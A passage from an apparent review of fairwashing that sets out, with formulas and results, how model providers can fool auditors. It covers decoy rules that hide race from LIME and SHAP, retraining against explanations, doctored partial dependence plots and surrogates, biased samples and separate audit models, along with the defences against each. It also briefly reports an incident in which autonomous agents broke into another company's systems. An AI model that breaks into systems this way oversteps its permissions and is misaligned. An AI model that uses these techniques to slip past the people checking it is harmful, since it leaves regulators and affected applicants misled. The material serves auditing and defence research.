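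The provider also has to know which method the auditor will use. Models built against LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built against SHAP fooled LIME only some of the time. Changing a method's settings did not stop the attacks. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied how quickly LIME discounts distant copies, and the attack on SHAP still worked when they changed the number of typical records.

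### When the detector makes mistakes

In a simplified model, race and the decoy are each coded 0 or 1. The biased rule outputs the value of race, and the harmless rule outputs the value of the decoy. LIME makes copies with both values chosen at random, and the detector misses a fifth of the copies regardless of those values.

| Race | Decoy | Output if caught (80%) | Output if missed (20%) | Average output |
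|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The linear formula that fits the last column is

$$\text{output} = 0.2 \times \text{race} + 0.8 \times \text{decoy},$$

so LIME reports a coefficient of about 0.2 for race and 0.8 for the decoy. In general, race gets the share of copies that the detector misses. It loses first place as soon as the detector catches more than half of them, but it disappears altogether only if the detector catches them all.

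Slack and colleagues tested how accurate the detector had to be on COMPAS. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many copies a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. LIME was very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. The attack began to work on SHAP at about 0.45, but its effect grew gradually, and hiding race completely took a very accurate detector. In the simplified model, a detector with no false alarms scores 0.89 if it misses a fifth of the copies and 0.67 if it misses half. Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread as evenly as in that model. The copies most easily mistaken for real records are probably those closest to the original, and LIME gives these the most weight, so a detector may need to be more accurate than it would in the simplified model.

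### Training a network to hide a feature

A provider can also retrain its network with a penalty on the network's own explanations. Heo, Joo and Moon altered image networks in 2019 to control their explanations. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, applied a similar idea to fairness. They took a trained network and continued training it on the objective

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|,$$

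where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction loss, $n$ the number of training records and $x_{ij}$ the value of the sensitive feature $j$ in record $i$. The second term is large if a small change in that feature would affect the loss. With $\alpha$ set to 3, a hundred rounds of training were enough.

Although the penalty applies only to gradients, it affected all six explanation methods tested, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On the Adult dataset, LIME ranked gender among the original networks' top five features for an average of 4,029 training records. After the extra training, that number fell to 29. For SHAP, it fell from 3,821 to almost zero. The effect also appeared on records not used in training, and across ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature.

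A feature can have a gradient of zero at every real record and still decide the outcome. Code gender as 0 or 1 and let it contribute

$$s(g) = 3g^2 - 2g^3$$

to the score. The derivative is $6g(1-g)$, which is zero at both 0 and 1, so a gradient map gives gender no importance for anyone. Yet switching from 0 to 1 raises the score by a full point. All the slope lies between the two values, where there are no people.

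This would not work against integrated gradients, because a path from 0 to 1 crosses the slope. The networks in the experiment probably also shifted some of gender's influence to related features. Dimanov and colleagues mention one such feature, marital status, which reveals gender when its value is "husband" or "wife". Even so, the retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that they had not stopped using it.

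The retraining also lowered test accuracy by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature, and changed the predictions for 7% to 19% of test records. Its effect on fairness was unpredictable, with some networks becoming less fair, some fairer, and others hardly changing. A provider that wants to preserve a particular bias would therefore do better with the two-rule model. But the results show that a low importance score for gender is little evidence of whether a network treats men and women equally.

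### Directions that real data never takes

Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that a provider can reshape a network's gradients in directions that real data never takes. A car insurer offers a simple case. Suppose every customer passed the driving test at 18, so that years of driving equal age minus 18, and the insurer's score is

$$f = 2 \times \text{age}.$$

Now add a term that is zero for every customer:

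$$\tilde f = 2 \times \text{age} - 2 \times (\text{age} - 18 - \text{years of driving}) = 36 + 2 \times \text{years of driving}.$$

Both formulas give a 40-year-old with 22 years of driving a score of 80, and they agree for everyone else. But the gradient for age is 2 in the first formula and 0 in the second, so an explanation of the second shows no use of age.

More generally, if $h(x)$ is zero for every real record, the provider can use $f + k\,h$ with any number $k$. Its predictions on real records stay the same, while its gradient changes by $k \nabla h$. The provider can change the gradient in many directions this way when features are closely related, as neighbouring pixels are in a photograph. If the relation is only approximate, the predictions change a little. For example, a customer who passed the test at 19 would score 2 points less under the second formula.

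An auditor can remove the added part by looking only at directions in which the data varies. If age and years of driving each rise by one, both formulas add 2 points. But the auditor then learns only the combined effect of the two features and can't tell which of them the insurer uses.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To plot driver's age, a program sets the age in every customer's record to 20, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each other age:

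$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr),$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ is record $i$ without feature $j$. Guidance from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in the United States expects insurers to supply plots of this kind when they use tree-based models to set rates. The plot has the same weakness as LIME, because it gives some customers an age of 20 and 40 years of driving.

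Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, used this to draw whatever curve they wanted. As in the two-rule attack, a detector sends realistic records to the original model. Unrealistic ones get a made-up prediction that brings the average to the target. If the detector flags a share $\lambda$ of the records at some age, and the others have an average prediction of $\rho$, the made-up prediction is

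$$\gamma = \frac{\text{target} - (1-\lambda)\,\rho}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the insurer wants the plot to show 0.12 claims a year at every age. At age 20, the detector flags 70% of the records, and the model's predictions for the rest average 0.20 claims. The made-up prediction must then be (0.12 − 0.3 × 0.20)/0.7, or about 0.086. The model still predicts more claims for real 20-year-olds. If the detector flagged only 10% of the records, the made-up prediction would have to be −0.6 claims, an obvious sign of tampering. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the made-up values can fall outside the possible range.

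They tested the attack on nearly 100,000 French car insurance records. A single altered model flattened the plots for driver's age and vehicle value while keeping most of the original predictions. Age is an easy target in this dataset because its correlation with the age of the driving licence is 0.92. In COMPAS, where the strongest correlation with age is only −0.58, the attack still flattened the plots for age and race. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, it hid a feature that mattered and made a useless one look important. About 92% of real records kept their original prediction. The plots were visibly curved instead of straight, so weak correlations make the attack less precise but don't prevent it.

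One way to catch this is to draw a separate curve for each customer instead of a single average. These curves jump wherever the detector switches rules. Xin and colleagues found the jumps easy to see when they drew every curve, but much less so when they drew only the 10th and 90th percentiles. They warn that a more careful attacker might be able to smooth the jumps.

### Counterfactuals that are cheaper for some people

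Counterfactual explanations can hide a different kind of bias, in which one group has to change more than another to get a good decision. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks that appear to require the same changes from both groups. But anyone whose record contains a small, secret alteration can get a good decision with much less change.

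The trick exploits the way programs search for counterfactuals. Many of them, including the method of Wachter and colleagues, start at the applicant's own record and move step by step towards a nearby record that the model would approve. The search stops at the first one it reaches, even if another is closer to the applicant's record. Slack and colleagues trained the model and the alteration together, so that the search ends far away when it starts from an ordinary record and nearby when it starts from an altered one. The training objective rewarded accurate predictions, a small alteration, counterfactuals that required equally large changes from both groups when records were unaltered, and counterfactuals that required only small changes from the favoured group when its records were altered.

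The table gives the average distance to the counterfactual on Communities and Crime, for four search methods. Distances are comparable only within a row.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group, altered records | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| The same, favouring fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
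| Guided by typical examples | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

The networks' accuracy stayed within 1% of normal. An auditor who compared the first two columns would see almost no difference between the groups, except with DiCE, where the gap was 14%. A lender could add the alteration for applicants it favours and give them easier advice. Starting the search from many points around each record should help an auditor, because some starting points may lie on the other side of the ridge.

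### Defences that query the model

The two-rule attack fails if the explanation method uses only realistic copies, since these trigger the biased rule. But the auditor then has to know which combinations of features are realistic. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, object that learning this from data is harder than training the original classifier, and often impractical. Their objection is theoretical rather than based on a test against an attacker. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for copies that the auditor's sampler accepts but the provider's detector still recognises as copies. The provider usually has more data, so it may well have the better model of what is realistic.

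Realistic copies also make correlated features hard to separate. Xin and colleagues discuss a version of the partial dependence plot that averages only over records likely to occur at each age. This version would show a strong effect for years of driving even if the insurer used only age.

Combining LIME and SHAP looks promising because a model built to fool one may not fool the other. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the two attributions for each feature and tested the result on COMPAS. The combined method kept identifying race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, close to the point where LIME alone began to fail. Above that score, its ability to identify race declined more gradually than LIME's.

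This is weak evidence of protection because Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built against LIME or SHAP separately. They acknowledge that a fair test would need a detector built against the combination. An informed provider could presumably train its detector on both kinds of copy. Multiplying the attributions also causes problems. If LIME gives race an attribution of zero, the product is zero however large SHAP's attribution is, and two negative attributions produce a positive one.

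### Defences that use only real decisions

Two recent methods avoid altered copies. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes AXE, which grades explanations rather than producing them. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly in different ways.) Suppose an explanation names gender as the main reason for refusing an applicant. AXE finds the applicants most similar in gender alone and uses their decisions to predict this applicant's. It repeats this for every applicant and reports how often its predictions were right.

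If the model decides by gender, an explanation that names gender will score close to 1. On German Credit, it scored 0.99 or 1.00, while explanations that named the decoy scored 0.68 or 0.69. Always guessing the decision that men receive would score about the same as naming the decoy, since 69% of the applicants are men. Across ten models built with the two-rule attack, AXE always scored the correct explanation higher than the one that named the decoy. Two older measures, based on how the output changes when a feature is changed, got half of their comparisons wrong.

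Rule of Thumb, or RoT, produces its own explanations from past decisions. It learns one function per feature, so that the sum of the functions for any selection of features $J$ gives a rough prediction of the model's output:

$$f(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} r_j(x_j) + G\Bigr).$$

$G$ is a constant, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability if the model makes yes/no decisions. During fitting, the program hides randomly chosen features, so each $r_j$ has to be useful without the others. The value $r_j(x_j)$ serves as the importance of feature $j$ for that person. Rawal and colleagues tested RoT on ten versions of the attack. RoT ranked race or gender first in more than 89% of cases in every version, and in all cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP did so in no more than 5% of cases, with one exception.

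The attacks in both studies targeted LIME and SHAP, not the new methods. AXE and RoT should still withstand this kind of attack, because they never query the model on invented records and so can't be affected by how the provider alters its answers to them. To fool these methods, a provider would have to change its real decisions or give the auditor misleading records, which the next section covers.

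But both methods measure how well a feature predicts the decisions, and a feature can predict them even if the model doesn't use it. If an insurer set prices by age alone, years of driving would predict them almost as well. RoT can also miss a bias that changes direction. If a lender favoured men in one region and women in another, gender might add nothing to the prediction on average, and RoT's formula has no term for the combination of gender and region.

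In a 2026 article for executives based on the research into partial dependence plots, Huang and Hooker recommend an even simpler check, which is to compare the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands. They use the term "interpretability arbitrage" for satisfying regulators with clean plots while leaving decisions unchanged. Comparing outputs would have exposed the rules in the Slack experiments, because everyone of the same race or gender got the same decision. With subtler rules, a difference between groups is a reason to investigate but does not identify the cause.

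### Models simple enough to read

If the explanation is the model itself, a provider cannot make the two disagree. Xin and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, recommend simple models whenever they perform as well as complex ones. One option is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

$$f(x) = h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p).$$

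For such a model, the partial dependence plot of a feature is its curve $h_j$ plus a constant. Replacing one feature's value while keeping the others fixed cannot trigger a hidden rule, because each curve depends only on its own feature.

Earlier studies cited by Xin and colleagues found that additive models can match the accuracy of complex ones in some applications. In those cases, the provider loses little accuracy by using an additive model, and the auditor no longer has to guess what happens on unrealistic records. Xin and colleagues would accept a complex model with separate explanations only if accuracy is critical and the need for interpretation is fairly low. As a compromise, they suggest using a complex model to help design the features and a simple one to make the decisions. An auditor can also check a complex model by fitting an additive model to its predictions. If the additive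 model's curves differ from the partial dependence plots, somebody may have tampered with the plots.

A readable model can still be unfair. Dimanov and colleagues construct an example with one woman and four men, in which the model uses a single feature and ignores gender. The woman and two of the men deserve a good outcome. Those two men's values are above the cut-off and hers is below it, so they get the good outcome and she doesn't. An auditor who read the formula would see that it doesn't use gender, but would need to compare the outcomes to find the unfairness.

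The auditor also has to confirm that the provider uses the formula it published. For a formula as short as the loan score's, this takes only a calculator and a sample of past decisions that the provider did not select.

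## Controlling what an auditor is shown

A provider can also leave its model unchanged and control what the auditor sees. It can give the auditor a simplified copy that looks fairer than the original, a hand-picked sample of records, or answers that no one else receives. In all three cases, customers get the same decisions as before.

### A simplified copy with a smaller gap

Suppose a group of refused applicants complains, and an auditor asks the lender to explain how its model treated them. The lender can answer with a surrogate model, such as a short list of if-then rules. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of people for whom it gives the same decision as the real model. Most of the studies below define unfairness as the gap between two groups' approval rates.

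A surrogate can hide much of a gap in approval rates with very little loss of fidelity. Suppose the real model approves 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women, a gap of 0.13. A surrogate that refuses three of those men and approves four more women has a gap of only 0.06. It disagrees with the real model about 7 people out of 200, so its fidelity is 96.5%. When the groups are the same size, a surrogate with fidelity $F$ can reduce the apparent gap by up to $2(1-F)$. Even if an auditor requires 95% fidelity, a surrogate can hide a gap of 0.10.

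Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a program called LaundryML that searches for such surrogates:

1. Ask the real model for its decision on each person who complained.
2. Find the rule list that scores best on both imitation and apparent fairness.
3. Forbid one of the conditions in that list and search again, until there are 50 lists.
4. Pick the list that is most convenient to show.

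Step 2 minimises

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreements} + \beta\times\text{gap} + \lambda K,$$

where "disagreements" is the share of people on whom the surrogate and the real model differ, and $K$ is the number of rules. A higher $\beta$ puts more weight on looking fair, and $\lambda$ penalises long lists. From all the lists, Aïvodji and colleagues kept those with at most half the real model's gap and chose the most faithful.

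| Dataset | Gap, real model | Gap, surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The COMPAS surrogate got a quarter of the people wrong, so an auditor might well have rejected it. The Adult surrogate is more plausible. A tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second in the real Adult model and last in the surrogate.

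Explaining one decision at a time gives the provider even more freedom, because each surrogate only has to cover people similar to the one who complained. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women in the Adult data whom the model had rejected. With $\beta$ at 0.9, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that reproduced her rejection and showed no gap among her neighbours.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) suggests that auditors are unlikely to catch a doctored surrogate by testing it on a second group of people. The 2019 experiments had left that possibility open, because fidelity dropped slightly on people outside the group that complained. The 2021 study was larger, covering four datasets, four types of real model and three types of surrogate. Logistic-regression surrogates with at most half the real model's gap had a fidelity above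 92% on Adult, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. (The credit-card models had gaps of only about 0.03 to begin with, so there was little to hide.) Results were similar on unseen people.

The surrogates could also describe other models. One that matched a neural network on 95% of the Adult data matched three other types of model on 93% to 95%, so a provider could replace its model and keep using the old explanation.

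### Looking at who the surrogate gets wrong

Fidelity counts the surrogate's errors regardless of who they affect. In the example above, all three errors about men go against them, and all four errors about women go in their favour. In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues based a test on this pattern in *Washing The Unwashable*.

Let $T_a$ be the share of approved people in group $a$ whom the surrogate also approves, and $F_a$ the share of refused people whom it approves by mistake. If $\Delta$ is the real gap and $b_0$ the real approval rate of group 0, the surrogate's gap is

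$$(T_1 - F_1)\,\Delta + (T_0 - T_1)\,b_0 + (F_0 - F_1)(1-b_0).$$

The last two terms disappear if the surrogate makes the same errors in both groups, but the first term still shrinks the gap. When $T$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.05, the surrogate shows only 85% of the gap. An imperfect surrogate, even one built honestly, will therefore tend to understate an unfair model's unfairness. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate this effect completely.

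Deliberate fairwashing works through the last two terms. Shamsabadi and colleagues' test, FRAUD-Detect, measures how much the two groups' error rates differ and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. It needs only the two models' decisions on the people who complained. On COMPAS, halving the gap of a decision tree that imitated a random forest made this difference four times as large.

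Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a provider that knows about the test and keeps the difference below the threshold. One COMPAS model had a real gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could show a surrogate with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show undetected was 0.107. They count this as a success for the detector, but the provider has still hidden half the gap. With a lower threshold, a provider could hide less, but more honest providers would be wrongly accused.

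An auditor who can run FRAUD-Detect already has the model's real decisions, sorted by group, so she can calculate without the surrogate that the model approved 30% of the men and 17% of the women. FRAUD-Detect is useful mainly for showing that the provider's explanation was misleading, which is a separate charge from unfairness.

### Choosing among defensible explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that standard methods already give a provider plenty of explanations to choose from, so it may not need to doctor any. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may contest it. In an adversarial setting, the provider has no reason to prefer the most revealing explanation.

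They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method describes a different property of the model, and there is no correct answer to check it against. The provider controls the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data, and each of these can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this on small public datasets:

- Four attribution methods gave clearly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.
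- On German Credit, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. In a test on a typical person, fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another.
- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP explained a prediction they shared in different ways.
- SHAP's explanations of a breast-cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

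An examiner has to query the model even to check that an explanation fits it. Once she can do that, Bordt and colleagues say, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. With the source code and training data, she could rule out crude tampering, but she still couldn't prove that a different explanation was the right one.

The argument is strongest for attributions of complex models. The loan formula leaves a provider much less choice, and Bordt and colleagues expect most of their criticism not to apply to simple models, although they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting. It is also easier to hold a provider to a counterfactual. A lender can choose which one to send, but if it tells an applicant that earning £50,000 a year would have got her the loan, somebody can check that claim.

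A regulator could also remove most of the lender's choice by prescribing the method, settings and reference data. This could work even if, as Bordt and colleagues object, no default is uniquely right. Accounting rules contain many arbitrary conventions but still stop companies from picking whichever one makes them look best in a given year. The lender would still choose the model, which also affects the explanations.

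Most of the evidence consists of individual examples. These show that explanations differ, but give little indication of how often a provider could find one that leaves out a particular feature. The LaundryML results for individual women come closer to showing this.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make the stronger claim that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons in the same way about every group. They argue that whether a protected attribute influences the reasoning is a causal question. The answer depends on what would happen if the attribute changed, which records of past decisions cannot show without further assumptions. An auditor with query access can test part of this by changing the recorded sex and resubmitting the form, but she still won't know how the applicant's income or job history would have differed.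 The claim doesn't rule out finding specific cases of unequal treatment.

Testing decisions directly is good advice, but the test has to use representative people and the same model that customers face. A dishonest provider can interfere with both.

### Handing over a chosen sample

A lender approves 45% of men and 30% of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, below the 0.8 minimum in a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines. The auditor requests the records of 100 men and 100 women. The lender picks genuine records that include 42 approved men and 34 approved women, for a ratio of 0.81.

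The auditor would struggle to show that anything is wrong. In random samples of this size, each approval rate typically varies by about 5 percentage points, and these rates are only 3 and 4 points off. With 1,000 people from each group, the typical variation falls to about 1.5 points, so the same shifts would look suspicious.

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara introduced this attack in 2020 as "stealthily biased sampling". They checked their samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. For data with several features, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the records in one dataset would have to move to match the other.

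*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how far a provider can take this. In its set-up, an auditor calculates the ratio from the provider's sample, and a supervisory authority with the full dataset checks whether the sample is representative. For most of its tests, the authority draws many random samples of the same size, measures how far each is from the full data, and rejects the provider's sample if its distance falls outside the normal range.

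One of their attacks gives each record $i$ a probability of selection

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\xi\cdot\Phi_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\xi\cdot\Phi_j)},$$

where $\Phi_i$ records the person's group and decision, and the provider sets $\xi$ to produce the approval rates it wants. This is the smallest possible change to the data, as measured by KL divergence. In the lender's case, it makes an approved woman 13% more likely to enter the sample and a refused woman 6% less likely. Another attack swaps records for other real ones, each time choosing the swap that raises the ratio most for the least change. A third type altered people's features and sometimes produced impossible values, such as an age of −1. The tests caught this type easily.

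The provider can also keep drawing samples until one passes. Lafargue and colleagues drew 100 samples for each setting and kept the fairest one that passed all seven of their tests. The table shows the best ratio any attack achieved.

| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health cover | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
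| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The provider reached 0.8 on three of the seven datasets, two of which started close to the limit. In the third, on bank fraud, only about 1% of records had a positive outcome, so changing very few records was enough. On the other four datasets, the model remained clearly unfair. In every case, doubling the sample size reduced what the provider could achieve.

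These results assume that the provider knows which tests the authority will run. Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples and several different tests, and advise auditors not to let the provider choose the sample. An authority that holds the full dataset can calculate the true ratio itself.

SHAP compares each person with the average of a set of background records, and those records can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose a formula deducts 50 points from women. Each woman's sex gets an attribution of −25 if the background is 50 women and 50 men, but zero if it is all women, because they all have the same deduction. In a similar toy example from Bordt and colleagues, drawing the background from one group instead of both moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

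An all-female background would be easy to spot, but a background of 59 women and 41 men would pass a test at the usual 95% level, and it cuts the attribution from −25 to −20.5. As with test samples, larger backgrounds can be skewed less before a test detects it. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the background herself.

### Separate answers for the audit

European rules require some large platforms to give outsiders access for research and audits, often through a dedicated interface (the section on law covers these duties). The provider runs that interface, so it can connect outsiders to a different model from the one its customers use.

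An auditor who sees nothing else cannot detect this. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues give a short proof in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. The provider sees the auditor's queries and knows how she will measure fairness. Some set of answers must be able to pass, or every provider would fail and the audit would be pointless. A dishonest provider can return exactly those answers, and they will look the same as a fair model's answers no matter how many queries the auditor sends.

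The provider may have to falsify many decisions, though. If a lender approves 50% of men and 12% of women, the ratio is 0.24. To reach 0.8, it has to show approvals for 40% of women, which means falsifying 28 of every 88 refusals of women, or 32%. The lender from the sampling example, which approves 45% of men and 30% of women, would have to falsify only 6 of every 70, or 9%.

### Comparing the answers with independent data

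To catch false answers, the auditor needs a second source that the provider doesn't control, such as decisions that volunteers received through the ordinary website. If 2% of the answers differ and every comparison is exact, the chance of finding at least one difference in 150 comparisons is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95.$$

A single mismatch is then enough to show that the two sources differ. Researchers have found discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for researchers and its public app during the 2024 European elections. The section on documented cases covers a related problem with Meta's Ad Library. A discrepancy can also come from a technical fault, so it doesn't prove intent.

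Exact comparisons are rare, because the two sources often record different things. A recruitment site's audit interface may have a field for sex, while the CVs candidates upload show only a name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest guessing the sex from the last letter of the first name, which is right for 94.2% of the French names they used. Wrong guesses for the other 5.8% can produce mismatches even if the provider is honest.

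If the provider falsifies a share $\gamma$ of its answers and a share $p$ of honest comparisons match, the expected share of mismatches is

$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p).$$

With $\gamma$ at 2% and $p$ at 94.2%, the expected mismatch rate is 7.6% for the dishonest provider and 5.8% for an honest one. In 150 comparisons, the auditor would expect about 11 mismatches from the dishonest provider and 9 from the honest one. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, she has to tolerate up to 14 mismatches, which reduces her chance of catching the dishonest provider from 95% to about 16%.

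She can make up for the noise with more data. The next table, calculated with the same formula, shows how many comparisons she needs for a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 2% of its answers, with a 5% risk of falsely accusing an honest one.

| Honest comparisons that match | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 149 |
| 99% | about 530 |
| 94.2% | about 2,150 |
| 85% | about 7,300 |

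The last row roughly describes an auditor who relies on prior knowledge. In earlier work summarised by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor checks the provider's answers against a private set of cases with known correct answers. A private set avoids the need to collect decisions from customers, but it is expensive to build. Even an honest model makes mistakes, so if it is right 85% of the time, the other 15% of its answers look like possible lies.

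Larger lies are much easier to find. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a provider whose real model had a ratio of 0.24 on the Adult data. The provider had to falsify 32% of women's refusals before an auditor with only the audit interface began to judge the model fair. With name-based matching and 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the falsification 70% of the time. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the paper's formula gives a detection rate of almost 100% for the same inputs. The paper also offers a general formula for the rate of lying beyond which a single source is useless. As printed, this formula gives a negative number whenever the required ratio is 0.8, so regulators couldn't yet use it to set an audit budget.

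Comparisons also use queries that the auditor could have used to measure fairness. In the simulation, about 340 comparisons raised detection to 100% but left a 57% margin of error on the fairness ratio.

None of this works if the provider recognises the auditor on the public site or supplies her estimate of the noise. To avoid recognition, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing network addresses and imitating ordinary users. If the auditor relies on the provider's noise estimate, the provider can falsify enough answers to cause mismatches in 34% of comparisons and tell her that 34% is normal.

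### Pooling the work of several auditors

One auditor may not have enough suitable test cases. Hospitals or employers hold realistic ones, but each covers only part of the population, and privacy rules may stop them from sharing records. They can share totals instead. Each reports how many cases it tested from groups A and B and how many got a positive decision, and the combined gap for $n$ auditors is

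$$\frac{a_1+\dots+a_n}{A_1+\dots+A_n} - \frac{b_1+\dots+b_n}{B_1+\dots+B_n},$$

where auditor $i$ tested $A_i$ and $B_i$ cases and found $a_i$ and $b_i$ positive decisions. This equals the gap that a single auditor would find with all the cases.

It also lets a dishonest auditor make up totals on the provider's behalf. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested this on a language model that labelled online comments as toxic or harmless. The model flagged comments about Muslims more often than comments about Christians, with a true gap of 0.23. When two dishonest auditors joined twenty honest ones and reported large numbers of harmless comments about Muslims, the measured gap fell within the range that counted as fair. Adding a third dishonest auditor pushed it past zero.

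Taking the median of the auditors' results, or dropping the most extreme ones, works poorly here. Honest auditors who test very different populations get very different results, and the audit needs some of the extreme ones to be representative. Biswas and colleagues' system, Auditopus, instead compares each auditor with its own past results. The audit runs in rounds with a fixed number of queries per auditor. An honest auditor draws from the same set of cases every time, so its totals stay consistent, but a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its totals to cancel out the others. Auditopus gives less weight to auditors whose totals are inconsistent.

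When 23% of auditors were dishonest, the error in the estimated gap stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with up to 0.26 for standard methods of discounting outliers. Even when 49% were dishonest, the system never passed a model that was moderately or very unfair. Models just outside the fair range were the hardest to judge, because a small shift changes the verdict. The dishonest auditors in this study worked separately, and a coordinated group might distort the results more.

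Auditopus doesn't address false answers from the provider. Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell audit queries from ordinary traffic, which is true only if auditors send their queries through the same channel as other users.

### What deeper access adds

Auditors often ask to see inside the model, and companies resist because of trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this access helps. They trained thousands of small classifiers, then trained neural networks to audit them. They varied how much of each classifier the auditing network could see, how many queries it could make and the size of the auditing network.

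Access made little difference when estimating the gap between two groups. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

In the test of whether an auditor could detect false answers, the provider answered her query with the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues scored detection by how often a false response looked more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. An auditor who saw only the decisions scored about 0.50, however many queries she made. Seeing the model's raw score as well added 0.08 on average. Seeing the last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. This brought the total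 to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

The test also detects only one kind of deception. The provider's deception was detectable because the layers came from a different input. A provider that ran a complete second model on the auditor's real query would produce layers that fit the query. The auditor could inspect that second model's internals and still learn nothing about the model that customers use.

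More access can even make an auditor's results worse. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. For one new type, access to the hidden layers made the results worse, possibly because the detectors had learned details specific to the original lies.

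The terms of an auditor's access may matter more than its technical depth. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices and could examine seven questions agreed in advance. They were not allowed to query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

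### Proving which model made the decision

Cryptography could prevent a provider from showing auditors a different model from the one its customers use. The provider first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which shows that the committed model produced the answer from the given input, also without revealing the weights. If the auditor and the customers check their proofs against the same commitment, the provider can't use different models for them.

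The guarantee is stronger than any statistical comparison, because a single false answer would fail the check. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than making the decision, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that current regulation doesn't provide for these proofs. The proofs also have to accompany the customers' decisions. If only the audit interface supplies them, they show that the provider used the committed model for the audit, but not that it used the same model for customers.

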